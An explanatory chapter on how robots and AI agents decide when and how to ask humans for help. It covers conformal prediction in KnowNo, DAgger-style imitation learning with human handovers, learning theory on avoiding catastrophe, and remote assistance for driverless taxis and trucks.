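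### Choosing words that a listener will understand

*Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) deals with how a robot should word a request for help. The robots in the study assembled a small IKEA table, which took 48 steps, and something went wrong about every two minutes. After a failure, the system worked out what a person could do to fix it, such as handing over a particular table leg. It then searched a small grammar for a sentence requesting that action.

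The program had learned from examples how well words fit objects and actions. It scored each sentence by the chance that a listener would choose the right action:

score = fit to the wanted action / total fit to all the actions the listener might take

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two white legs and the robot needs the one on the black table. "Give me the white leg" fits both legs equally well, at 0.9, so its score is 0.9/1.8 = 0.5. "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" fits the needed leg at 0.8 and the other at 0.1, so its score is 0.8/0.9 = 0.89. A simpler version of the program scored only the fit to the wanted action, so it would choose the shorter, ambiguous sentence, because 0.9 is higher than 0.8.

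In an online test, people read a request, looked at a picture of the scene and picked which of five videos showed what they would do.

| Request | Picked the right video |
|---|---|
| "Help me" | 21% |
| Fixed template ("Please hand me part 2") | 47% |
| Best fit to the wanted action | 52% |
| Most likely to make the listener choose the right action | 64% |
| Written by the researchers | 94% |

Guessing would give 20%, so people learned nothing from "Help me". Modelling the listener helped, but the program still did far worse than a human writer. Many of its failures came from vague prepositions, as when people confused a leg "near" the table with one "under" it.

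Tellex and colleagues then had 16 people work on a task of their own while the robots built furniture nearby. For eight of them, the robots said only "Please help me", and for the other eight they used the listener model. People fulfilled 57% of requests without any mistake in the first group and 78% in the second. The second group also took less time on requests other than handing over a part (25 seconds rather than 33) and fulfilled more requests within a minute (80% rather than 70%), but with so few people these two differences could be due to chance. The robots also depended heavily on the experimenters, who had to step in 34 times to protect the hardware or break a software loop, and restarted crashed programs five times.

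These robots asked only after something had failed. A robot about to put a metal bowl in a microwave should ask before it acts, so it needs a rule for how uncertain it must be to ask.

### KnowNo and prediction sets

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, propose such a rule for robots that use a language model to plan. Their system, KnowNo, works in four steps:

1. The language model reads a description of the scene and the user's instruction, and proposes four different next actions. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E.
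2. The program asks the model which option is correct and records the probability it gives to each letter. These probabilities are the scores.
3. Every option with a score at or above a fixed threshold goes into the prediction set.
4. If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose from the set.

Using a single letter for each option prevents the length of its description from affecting its score. A language model computes the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, so a long description of an action would score lower than a short one even if both actions were equally good plans.

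The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which also set the alarm threshold for the taxiing aircraft. The method turns scores into sets of actions with a known error rate, even if the scores are not calibrated. Engineers collect a calibration set of practice scenarios in which they know the right action, and look at the model's scores for those actions.

Suppose there are N practice scenarios and one new one. If they all come from the same source in the same way, nothing marks out the new one, so its right action is equally likely to have the lowest score of the N + 1, the second lowest, and so on. If the threshold is the m-th lowest of the practice scores, the new right action falls below it only when it ranks among the lowest m of all N + 1. The chance of that is at most m/(N + 1). For an error rate of at most ε, engineers therefore choose

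m = ε(N + 1), rounded down

### A threshold from 20 practice cases

Here are 20 invented scores that a model gave to the right action, from lowest to highest:

0.08, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.36, 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, 0.60, 0.64, 0.69, 0.73, 0.77, 0.81, 0.85, 0.88, 0.91, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98

If the engineers want the right action in the set at least 85% of the time, ε is 0.15 and m is 0.15 × 21 = 3.15, rounded down to 3. The threshold is the third-lowest score, 0.22. The chance of leaving out the right action is 3/21, or about 14%.

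Suppose a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, and someone tells the robot to "place the bowl in the microwave". The model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal one and 0.10 to the other three options together. Both bowls score above the 0.22 threshold, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the instruction is "place the plastic bowl in the microwave", the scores might be 0.88 for plastic, 0.09 for metal and 0.03 for the rest. Only the plastic bowl is above the threshold, so the robot goes ahead.

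A stricter target makes the robot ask more questions. For a 95% target, m is 1 and the threshold drops to 0.08. The metal bowl, at 0.09, now enters the set even after the clear instruction, so the robot asks an unnecessary question. For a 99% target, m rounds down to zero and no threshold is low enough, so the set must contain every option and the robot always asks. To avoid this, a 99% target needs at least 99 practice scenarios.

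Twenty scenarios are also too few because the 14% is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected, and they will collect only one. About 1 in 100 sets of 20 would give a threshold that keeps the right action 64% of the time or less. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and built in a margin, so that at least 99% of possible calibration sets would meet the target. For a target of 85%, this means aiming for about 89%. Labelling 400 scenarios took them an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

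### How often KnowNo asks

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that treats the same scores as true probabilities and adds options to the set, most probable first, until their probabilities reach a chosen total. For a fair comparison, they tuned the simpler method until it planned as well as KnowNo in simulation, then counted how many questions real robots asked with each method. One robot fetched and threw away things in an office kitchen. The other sorted toy food by a person's tastes, but was given only some of them.

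| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting, simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |

KnowNo's plans met the targets of 85% in the kitchen and 75% for sorting, and it asked 14 percentage points less often than the simpler method in each task. But it still asked for help with two decisions in three, so it was far from independent. In the sorting task, it asked at least once in 92% of the trials. The researchers had deliberately included many ambiguous instructions in the tests.

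They also tried asking the language model directly whether it was certain. This worked well at some success rates, but the engineers couldn't choose the rate. Another method asked the model the question 20 times with different examples and counted the answers. It did well when the target success rate was low, but it took 20 times as much computation, and sometimes none of the 20 answers was the right option.

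How often KnowNo asks for help depends on the model's scores. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, the new model tended to score the letters D and E higher than A and B, whatever those letters stood for. KnowNo still found the right plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help 86% of the time, up from 67%. At the extreme, a useless model might give all five options a score of 0.2 every time. The threshold set from the practice scores would then also be 0.2, so every set would contain all five options and the robot would meet its target by asking for help every time.

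Both of those models are several generations old. A better one should give the right action higher scores when the instruction is clear, so the robot would ask fewer unnecessary questions, though it would still need to ask when the instruction is ambiguous.

### What the guarantee covers

The mathematical guarantee is that the robot completes at least the target share of tasks, on average over new scenarios like those in the calibration set. It holds however bad the model's scores are. But several of its conditions matter more for a robot than for a program that only answers questions.

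The average doesn't measure how likely a robot is to choose correctly in a particular case or type of case. If three-quarters of instructions are clear and the rest are ambiguous, a robot could average 85% by choosing correctly for 95% of the clear ones and only 55% of the ambiguous ones.

The new scenarios must resemble the practice ones, as with the aircraft's monitor. If the engineers collected the practice scenarios in an office kitchen and the robot moves to a hospital, the error rate could be anything.

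The robot's guaranteed success rate depends on the person answering correctly. If the robot asks for help with 67% of its decisions and people answer wrongly one time in ten, their mistakes could raise the failure rate by up to 6.7 percentage points. A guaranteed success rate of 85% would then fall to about 78%.

The description of the scene also has to be right, and the robot has to be able to carry out the plan. Ren and colleagues name these requirements as the main limitation of their work. In the kitchen, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The limitation is serious for a robot that cannot tell what it is seeing. If the camera software reports one bowl when there are two, the language model receives a clear instruction and a false description, with nothing to indicate that either is unreliable.

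Finally, the guarantee counts all mistakes equally. Putting the metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as bringing the wrong drink, or as showing a person a list that lacks the right action, which harms nobody when the person stops the robot. If the delivery vehicle used a threshold of 0.22 on its classifier's output, and the classifier gave a probability of 0.95 to a bag and 0.05 to a child, the prediction set would contain only "bag". The vehicle would drive on, even though the earlier cost calculation showed that asking was the best plan at that probability.

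Engineers could set a separate threshold for "child", using only practice scenes that contain a child. The ranking argument also holds within that group. But to keep "child" in the set for 99.9% of children, they would need at least 999 such scenes, and the vehicle would ask a human about many more bags.

### Tasks with several steps

Even if each set has an 85% chance of containing the right action, a task with many steps can succeed much less than 85% of the time. Later decisions also depend on earlier ones, so engineers can't treat the steps as independent samples from the same distribution.

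KnowNo deals with this by calibrating on whole tasks. For each practice task, the engineers record the lowest score the model gave to a correct action at any step, and choose the threshold from those lowest scores as before. The robot uses that threshold at every step. If the lowest score for a correct action in a new task is above the threshold, the scores for correct actions at all the other steps are too, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

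*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) applies this idea to programs that follow directions through a building, such as "enter the second door". Routes vary in length, and the choices change at every step. The paper also adjusts the threshold to include more options when the program's best option has a low probability. It uses one number from each practice route, taken from the route's worst step.

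Ordinary conformal prediction pools all the steps as if they were unrelated. In a comparison using a navigation program called DUET and a target of 90%, this pooled method included the right move at 85% of steps and ENCP at 97%. ENCP's sets were much larger, averaging 6.7 moves compared with 2.6 for the pooled method, because in ENCP a single difficult step determines the score for its whole route.

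Calibration worked less well when the surroundings changed. When Feliren and colleagues drew practice and test routes at random from the same pool, the share of routes with the right move in every set was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. That share fell below the target in five of six combinations of program and dataset when they calibrated in buildings that the programs knew from training and tested in new ones. Statisticians can correct for some changes of this kind by giving more weight to practice cases that resemble the new conditions, but only if they know how much more common such cases have become.

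With sets this large, a robot that asked whenever it had more than one option would ask very often. Feliren and colleagues instead had DUET ask only when the set exceeded a certain size. In their simulation, the helper always gave the right move.

| DUET asks when the set has | Help rate | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 moves | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 moves | 32.3% | 91.1% |
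| More than one move | 68.7% | 98.8% |

The first questions help the most. Raising the share of decisions on which the robot asks for help from 0% to 32% adds about 20 successful routes in every 100, while raising it from 32% to 69% adds fewer than eight. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, since a real helper makes mistakes. The experimenters also tried the size limits on the test routes themselves, so an engineer who had to choose a limit in advance might get worse results. Once a helper changes the route, the coverage guarantee no longer strictly applies.

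### Unclear instructions and missing skills

KnowNo's questions are based on the assumption that the robot can do whatever the person picks. Yuan and colleagues drop this assumption. Their robot arm acts, asks a question or requests physical help. The system takes ten sample movements from the robot's control program and uses a world model to predict where each would lead. A vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words, for example "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole", and these become the options in a multiple-choice question, together with "none of the above".

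The robot then chooses its response based on the prediction set. If the set contains a single movement, the robot acts, and if it contains several options, the robot asks a question. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot probably lacks the skill and needs a person to take the controls.

This depends on the model noticing what it doesn't know, and vision-language models tend to be overconfident. Suppose the user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten sample movements lead to the right-hand hole. Asked directly, the model picks that hole with near certainty, because nothing else is on offer. Yuan and colleagues therefore split the question in two. The model first lists what the user might mean and how likely each meaning is, then judges the options separately for each meaning:

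score of an option = Σ (chance of a meaning × chance that the option is right for that meaning)

If the model gives a 10% chance that the user is left-handed, the right-hand hole scores 0.9 and "none of the above" scores 0.1. With a threshold below 0.1, both options are in the set and the robot asks. If the user turns out to be left-handed, only "none of the above" remains, and the robot asks for physical help.

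*Introspective Planning*, by Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), also tries to improve the model's scores before anyone sets a threshold. It builds a collection of worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty and uses them to guide the language model, so that the model's uncertainty matches the real ambiguity of the task.

Yuan and colleagues calibrated on 80 scenarios, half of them with ambiguous instructions, and tested on 40 more. Their scores met the 85% target in simulation and on two real tasks, placing a cup in a bin and fitting a block into a hole. They also gave the best balance between coverage and the number of questions. When told to reason step by step, the model often flagged ambiguity where there was none, and in some versions the robot asked about nearly everything.

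In the cup task, an earlier method that relied on the model's choice raised the success rate by 45 percentage points when the instruction was clear but by only 15 when it was ambiguous. Adding calibrated questions raised the success rate for ambiguous instructions by another 15 points.

They also measured how much of the time a person had to control the robot, counting each clarifying question as one step of control.

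| Who or what triggers the human's help | Cup | Block | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues' system | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| A person who watches and steps in | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| Disagreement among several control programs | 16% | 26% | 27% |

Disagreement among control programs was a poor trigger for asking a human, because there are many good ways to pick up a cup and the programs may differ when nothing is wrong. In the block task, the person watching the robot stepped in almost as rarely as the new system asked for help, but had to watch the whole time, which the figures don't count.

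### Yes-or-no checks, lists and open questions

Once a robot has decided to ask, it can offer one answer to confirm, give a list to choose from or ask an open question. None of these experiments compared the three forms, so the arguments for each are based mostly on how it works.

Suppose the delivery vehicle's classifier assigns a probability of 0.5 to a bag, 0.2 to a child, 0.2 to a dog and 0.1 to a cardboard box. The question "Is it a bag?" is quick to answer and yields 1 bit of information, the most that any yes-or-no question can. Asking the human to choose from all four yields 1.76 bits on average. But if the vehicle would drive over a bag and stop for anything else, the extra 0.76 bits wouldn't change what it does. They would be useful if the vehicle would wait for a dog to leave and steer round a box.

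A yes-or-no question tells the robot only whether its own guess is right. A "no" leaves it to choose among the other possibilities, and a "yes" may come from a helper who glanced at a blurred picture and accepted the suggestion. If the helper says the wrong word, nothing else in the answer reveals the mistake. A remote worker once gave a driverless car a wrong answer about a school bus. The question also has to match the decision. The truthful answer to "Is it a bag?" is "yes" even when the bag is full of bricks, so "Can I safely drive over it?" is a better question if the helper can see enough to know.

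A list shows the person what the robot is considering. If both bowls are on it, the person learns that the instruction was unclear, which a question about one bowl might not reveal. If the right answer is missing, people may pick the nearest thing to it. KnowNo's "option not listed here" only partly solves this problem, because it is one of the five scored options and can drop out of the prediction set like any other. The person must then know that they can stop the robot.

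Long lists are harder to read, and their order may influence the answer. When several actions are acceptable, KnowNo's guarantee for tasks with several steps requires the person to choose the acceptable one that the model ranked highest, so the robot lists the actions from highest to lowest ranked. If a user who wants any soft drink picks the second can on the list, the guarantee no longer applies.

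The answer to an open question such as "What is in front of me?" can include something that no list would contain, for example that the object is a ball and a child is running after it. But an open question takes longer to answer, and the robot has to interpret the reply. People may also assume that a robot that asks in fluent sentences understands more than it does. In the furniture study, some participants answered a request with a question, and the robots could not reply.

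An open question can still be specific. "Help me" didn't make clear what help the robot needed, whereas CoBot asked where it was. The answer could be any point on the floor, but answering took only eight seconds because the visitor just had to click on a map. CoBot then spread its new position estimates around that point in case the click was slightly off.

A robot can check its interpretation of an open reply before it acts. In Yuan and colleagues' system, the vision-language model turns the user's answer into a new instruction and recomputes the prediction set, and the robot keeps asking until one option is left. This works for a robot arm with a patient user. A robot also needs a plan for when no answer comes. The furniture robots waited 60 seconds, said "Never mind, I'll take it from here", and moved on to another part of the assembly.

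## Robots that learn from the answers

When a person answers a question from KnowNo, the robot uses the answer to choose its next action. The system does not learn from the answer, so it may ask the same question the next day. If a robot also stores each answer with the sensor data, the answer can prevent a mistake now and serve as a training example later.

### Confidence-based autonomy

The robot in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* asks for a demonstration when its classifier has low confidence or when its situation is unlike any that the teacher has demonstrated. Each condition has its own threshold.

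The confidence threshold comes from the classifier's mistakes. The program holds back some of the demonstrations, tests the classifier on them and averages the confidence of the wrong answers. Suppose the classifier wrongly chose "left" three times, with confidences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The average is 0.6, so the robot asks whenever it would go left with a confidence of 0.6 or less. Each decision boundary gets its own threshold, because some actions are harder to tell apart than others. Using the average lets through some of the known mistakes, such as the one at 0.7, so engineers who want a more cautious robot can base the threshold on the highest value instead.

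For the second threshold, the robot measures how far its situation is from the most similar one in the demonstrations. It asks a human for help when that distance is more than three times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrations. Confidence alone would miss some of these cases. If the demonstrations form a ring, for example, many classifiers are most confident in the centre, where they have no data.

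The robot can still be confidently wrong, so the teacher can also correct it without being asked. If the robot drives too close behind another car, the teacher can show that it should have changed lanes. The program attaches this correction to the moment when the robot made its decision, not when the teacher reacted.

Chernova and Veloso tested the method on a simulated motorway. The learner's car always travelled at 60 miles an hour and the others at 20 to 40, so it could avoid collisions only by changing lanes. Every version started with the same 300 demonstrations.

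| Who chose the demonstrations | Total demonstrations | Time in contact with other cars, final test |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, guessing what would help | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Robot, one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Robot, automatic thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, only correcting mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Robot's requests and teacher's corrections | 703 | 0% |

The demonstrations the robot chose were more useful than those the teacher chose, but only corrections eliminated the last collisions. The full method needed 156 more demonstrations than corrections alone, which Chernova and Veloso attribute to requests in situations where the robot would have chosen the right action anyway. But the robot collided 188 times during training with the full method, compared with 278 times with corrections alone, because asking prevented many of its early mistakes.

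One of the researchers was the only teacher, and the simulator paused whenever the robot asked for help, which would not be possible on a real motorway. In some situations, the robot would also never stop asking. If an obstacle is straight ahead and the teacher sometimes passes it on the left and sometimes on the right, the demonstrations conflict and the robot remains unsure. A later version of the system can record that both actions are acceptable.

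### Why imitation drifts off course

Behaviour cloning, which trains a robot on recordings of an expert at work, often fails. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain why in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Experts rarely get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of getting out of it. Once the robot drifts a little, its camera shows views missing from the recordings. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further off course.

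Suppose a robot makes a mistake on one in 1,000 familiar steps. If it always got back on course at once, it would average 0.1 mistakes in a task of 100 steps. If every step after its first mistake were also wrong, it would average 4.9. For a task of 200 steps, the averages are 0.2 and 18.8, so in the second case doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the number of mistakes. For a robot with an error rate of ε in situations the expert encounters, the expected number of mistakes in a task of T steps can be as high as T²ε.

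Their solution, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects training data in the situations that the robot itself gets into:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy control the robot, and record the situations it encounters.
3. Have the expert label each situation with the right action.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, train a new policy and go back to step 2.

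This resembles Lewis and Gale's loop, except that the learner's own actions produce the examples and the expert labels all of them. The number of mistakes then grows in proportion to T instead of T², if the expert could recover quickly from any single mistake and some policy of the chosen type can imitate the expert well in the situations collected.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. Training on more of the expert's laps did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the kart no longer fell off. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against one. DAgger's later rounds included that situation, and the policy learned to get free.

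A real robot can crash while a half-trained policy is in control, and an expert needs a lot of time to label every situation. The labels may also be poor. Zhang and Cho (2016) point out in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that people steer badly when their steering has no effect on the car.

### Deciding when the human takes over

Zhang and Cho's version, SafeDAgger, adds a second network that predicts whether the robot's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. When it predicts that it will, the expert takes over to prevent a mistake, and only these situations go into the new training data. Zhang and Cho set the threshold so that about 20% of the first training examples counted as unsafe.

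They tested it in a racing simulator, where the expert was a program with access to every car's position. Even a policy trained only on recordings completed every lap when the second network could hand control to the expert, which it did 7% of the time on an empty track and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly by itself. A human driver would need warning before taking over, so they also trained the second network to predict the difference one second ahead, with similar results.

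Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, object that one limit on the difference between the robot's action and the expert's can't suit every situation. A small steering error is harmless on an open road but not beside a wall. Their method lets the robot act only if its action is close to the expert's and the members of an ensemble also predict similar actions. They assume that experts avoid danger, so unfamiliar situations, where the predictions differ, are more likely to be dangerous.

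That assumption fails for tasks that are dangerous even when the expert does them. A robot that feeds people has to bring a fork close to someone's mouth at every meal. The situation is familiar, so the ensemble may agree, but a small error could hurt the person. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore hands control to the human if the situation is novel or risky. It measures novelty by the disagreement of an ensemble. It assesses risk with another network, trained to estimate the chance that the robot will complete its task from its present state.

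The user sets how often the robot should ask for help, such as on 1% of steps. The program then sets each threshold at a level that only 1% of the robot's earlier states exceeded. The robot gets control back only when its proposed action is close to the human's and its estimated risk is below the median of its earlier states. These conditions are stricter than the ones for asking for help because control could otherwise switch back and forth every few moments.

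### ThriftyDAgger's success rate and workload

In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. After training, each policy made 100 attempts without help. The table also shows the average amount of human help per successful training attempt.

| Method | What triggers a handover | Successes alone | Handovers | Human actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | No handovers | 24 | – | – |
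| SafeDAgger | Predicted difference from the human's action | 24 | 3.9 | 20 |
| LazyDAgger | The same, but with longer interventions | 48 | 1.5 | 13 |
| HG-DAgger | A human who watches constantly | 57 | 1.5 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | Novelty | 49 | 1.0 | 8 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | Risk | 49 | 0.8 | 35 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk | 73 | 0.9 | 44 |

ThriftyDAgger had the highest success rate but received the most human actions to learn from, about twice as many as HG-DAgger. Some of its advantage may come from having more data. The version that used only risk received nearly as many actions but succeeded far less often, which suggests that the choice of situations mattered too. When the robot could also ask for help after training, it succeeded in all 20 attempts.

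Whether ThriftyDAgger saves human effort depends on how long a handover takes. Hoque and colleagues calculate the burden by adding the switching time to the length of an intervention, then multiplying by the number of handovers. Based on the averages in the table, ThriftyDAgger burdens people less than SafeDAgger if a switch takes at least as long as about eight actions. Someone who has to stop other work and understand a new scene may well take that long.

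Ten people then supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and interrupted each person 7.9 times, compared with 5.1 tasks and 10.0 interruptions with LazyDAgger. The players found 33 matching pairs with ThriftyDAgger and 21 with LazyDAgger. With HG-DAgger, people had to watch all three robots and could not play, yet the robots completed only 5.1 tasks. ThriftyDAgger also required slightly fewer human actions than any of the other methods.

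When a real surgical robot had to wind a cable round four pegs, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded without human help in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger's in 10, a difference too small to mean much.

### A few people for many robots

*Fleet-DAgger* (2022) extends the problem to a few people supervising a large fleet. The system has to decide when each robot needs help and which robots get it first. Suppose 100 robots each need help 2% of the time, independently of one another. Two people could handle the average demand, but about a third of the time at least three robots would need help at once. A robot close to a person should then get help before one that can't find a cup. Requests may also come in bursts when every robot meets something new at the same time, such as the first snow of winter.

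If several robots share a policy, one person's answer can reduce later requests from all of them. In Chernova and Veloso's system, each robot instead has its own policy. The robots stop when they are unsure, so one teacher can help them one at a time, as long as stopping is safe.

*CubeDAgger* (2025), which deals with machines in constant motion, builds on EnsembleDAgger. In the version of EnsembleDAgger it describes, the expert supplies an action at every time step, which avoids a delay at handover but requires the expert's full attention.

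Yuan and colleagues train their robot arm on the physical corrections it requests. They leave the original policy unchanged and teach a small network to adjust its movements. The network adjusts at most half of the possible movements the robot samples, so that learning a new skill does not erase old ones. The training raised the success rate for ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points in both real tasks, on top of the gain from asking questions.

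They also recalibrate the system after it learns, because a threshold based on the old policy may not suit the new one, and its guarantee would no longer apply.

### When learning and safety need different questions

A single question can help a robot both act safely and learn when it is in danger because it lacks knowledge. Other questions serve only one of these purposes. A label that distinguishes a bag from a heap of leaves helps with training but not with driving. Conversely, suppose a parked van hides the same stretch of pavement every morning, and the delivery vehicle has thousands of recordings of it. Another label would barely improve the classifier, because the van still hides whatever is behind it. But the vehicle may need to ask each time, since a child could be there today.

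Preventing mistakes can also remove the examples a robot needs most. DAgger taught the kart to recover by letting it make mistakes. If a human takes over before every mistake, the robot never encounters the situations that follow one and may not know what to do when it eventually makes one alone. In Chernova and Veloso's experiment, the version that learned only from corrections needed fewer demonstrations but had 48% more collisions. Engineers can let a robot make mistakes in a simulator, or with padded objects at low speed, but not near a child.

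One way to combine the purposes is to add an answer's value now to its value later. Suppose a label would reduce the vehicle's penalty by 0.01 points on each of the next 200 similar objects, or 2 points in total. Asking a question on the road adds a penalty of 4 points, so the vehicle shouldn't ask just to learn. If the answer would also reduce the penalty for the present decision by 3 points, the total benefit is 5 points and the vehicle should ask.

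The vehicle could also save the recording for someone to label that evening. If the penalty for this is only 0.5, the label's training value alone justifies it. Engineers can therefore keep two lists, one for urgent questions on the road and another for labelling later. The second list should include some random recordings, because choosing only by novelty or doubt will miss some confident mistakes. Labelling later works well for naming objects in pictures, but less well for physical corrections, because by evening the half-inserted block is no longer there for a person to guide into its hole.

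### Learners that must not guess

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives one theoretical answer to how many questions a learner needs if it must never guess wrong. For every input, the learner must either give an answer that is accurate to within a chosen margin or say "I don't know", in which case it observes the correct answer, possibly with some noise. A class of problems is learnable in this sense if, with high probability, every answer the learner gives is accurate and the number of times it says "I don't know" stays below a fixed limit.

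The simplest such learner keeps a list of every rule that fits the answers it has received, and makes a prediction only when all the rules agree. Otherwise it says "I don't know", and the answer it then receives eliminates at least one rule. With 1,000 possible rules and no noise, it says "I don't know" at most 999 times, however long it runs.

A learner that never guesses may need many answers. Suppose it must choose among 1,000 rules, each placing a threshold at a different position on a line. If the inputs arrive in the worst order, each answer may eliminate only one rule, so the learner needs 999 answers. A learner that can choose its own questions, as in the high-low game, would need just ten. One that guesses by following the majority of the remaining rules, and sees the right answer every time, would make at most nine mistakes. A robot can't choose what appears in front of it, and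 even one mistake may be unacceptable, so it can't use either method.

The guarantee also requires the right rule to be on the list. If none of the rules describes plastic bags in the wind, they may all give the same wrong answer.

### How often a robot must ask to avoid catastrophe

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can make irreparable mistakes. Most learning theory allows any number of mistakes as long as the average loss per step shrinks to zero, which is not enough when a single mistake can be catastrophic. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. They therefore multiply the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at every step and compare the product with a mentor's. The mentor shows the agent what to do when it asks, and the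 agent receives no other feedback.

They assume that experience carries over between similar situations. An action that was safe when the mentor took it in one situation may be less safe in another than what the mentor would do there, but by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. For example, if the mentor braked for a child at noon, braking for a child at one o'clock should be nearly as safe.

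Even so, their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent can't use an answer from one section to learn what is safe in another.

Suppose an agent takes a million steps across 10,000 sections with two actions each, and asks 1,000 questions. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about 450,000 times. With L equal to 1, each wrong action adds an average risk of only one in 40,000. Together, these actions leave the agent about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe, although the mentor would certainly avoid it.

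The second result is positive but needs a further assumption. The agent must know a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and that set must be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. The algorithm gives each policy a weight, lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers, and picks a policy at each step according to these weights. It occasionally asks the mentor at random, and it also asks before taking any action that the mentor has not taken in a close enough earlier situation. The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits how bad each one can be.

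As the number of steps T grows, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor's falls to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks. The total number of questions can still keep rising. If n numbers describe each situation, the proven limit on that share shrinks roughly as

1 / T^(1/(4n + 2))

An agent whose input is a single number has to run 64 times as long to halve this limit, and one whose input is ten numbers has to run about four trillion times as long. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so although the theorem shows that an agent can eventually become self-sufficient, it doesn't show that a robot will do so within its working life. The true rate may be much better than the limit.

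In the research agenda described earlier, Plaut reports a later theorem for environments where actions have lasting effects and nobody resets the agent. In these environments, the agent's average loss per step compared with the mentor falls to zero, and so does its rate of asking. Plaut acknowledges that the algorithm needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. This is a serious problem for a robot whose perception is uncertain. If the camera misses a child, the street looks just like an empty one from yesterday, so the similarity check does not prompt the robot to ask for help.

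Another theorem, by Liaw and Plaut (2026), covers an agent without a mentor. The agent can follow its trained policy or a safe fallback that achieves nothing. It tries the trained policy only in situations fairly close to its training, and explores a wider range if it has longer to run. This works only if performance declines gradually as situations become less familiar, and if the fallback is safe everywhere.

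The theorems about agents with a mentor also assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. CoBot's visitors took about eight seconds to click on a map, and in that time the delivery vehicle would travel 80 metres.

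## Remote helpers for driverless cars

A driverless taxi cannot stop in traffic every time a person needs eight seconds to answer a question. At most companies, the vehicle therefore keeps control of its steering and brakes while a remote worker considers the question, and it treats the reply as advice. The industry calls this remote assistance, as opposed to remote driving, in which a person operates the vehicle over a radio link. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the helpers at Aurora, a driverless truck company, to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

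### How a Waymo car gets advice

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of some 3,000 vehicles. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), those vehicles gave more than 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week. With about one helper for every 43 cars, the helpers couldn't watch each car all the time. They respond only when a car sends a request.

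When the software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a specific question to an available helper who has passed a test on that type of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether the cabin is clean or somebody is still inside. In harder cases, the helper suggests a path round an obstacle. After answering, the helper returns to the pool and may help a different car next. In a letter to Edward Markey, a US senator who questioned seven companies about their helpers, Waymo said the average time from request to answer was "a matter of seconds", including the time the helper takes to look.

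The car can reject a helper's advice or delay acting on it. In a video Waymo published in 2024, a helper suggests a path, but a cyclist is about to ride into it, so the car waits. Once the road is clear, the car backs up, the helper proposes that it rejoin the traffic, and it does. Waymo says it checks every software release to make sure the cars still refuse unsafe paths. In 2025 it also had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit the programme, and the auditors confirmed that the programme followed the industry's guidelines for remote assistance.

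A separate team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing. It can also make a car stopped in a fast lane creep onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 it had done this only in training. Tesla gives its staff more control. As a last resort, they can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

The letter also states that Waymo's cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before a helper answers. A car may even send a request when it could confidently proceed, as an extra check. This is sensible while helpers are available, because the car can keep looking while it waits for an answer. But it also means that the cars could do without many of their requests, which matters when helpers are scarce.

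### What the companies disclosed

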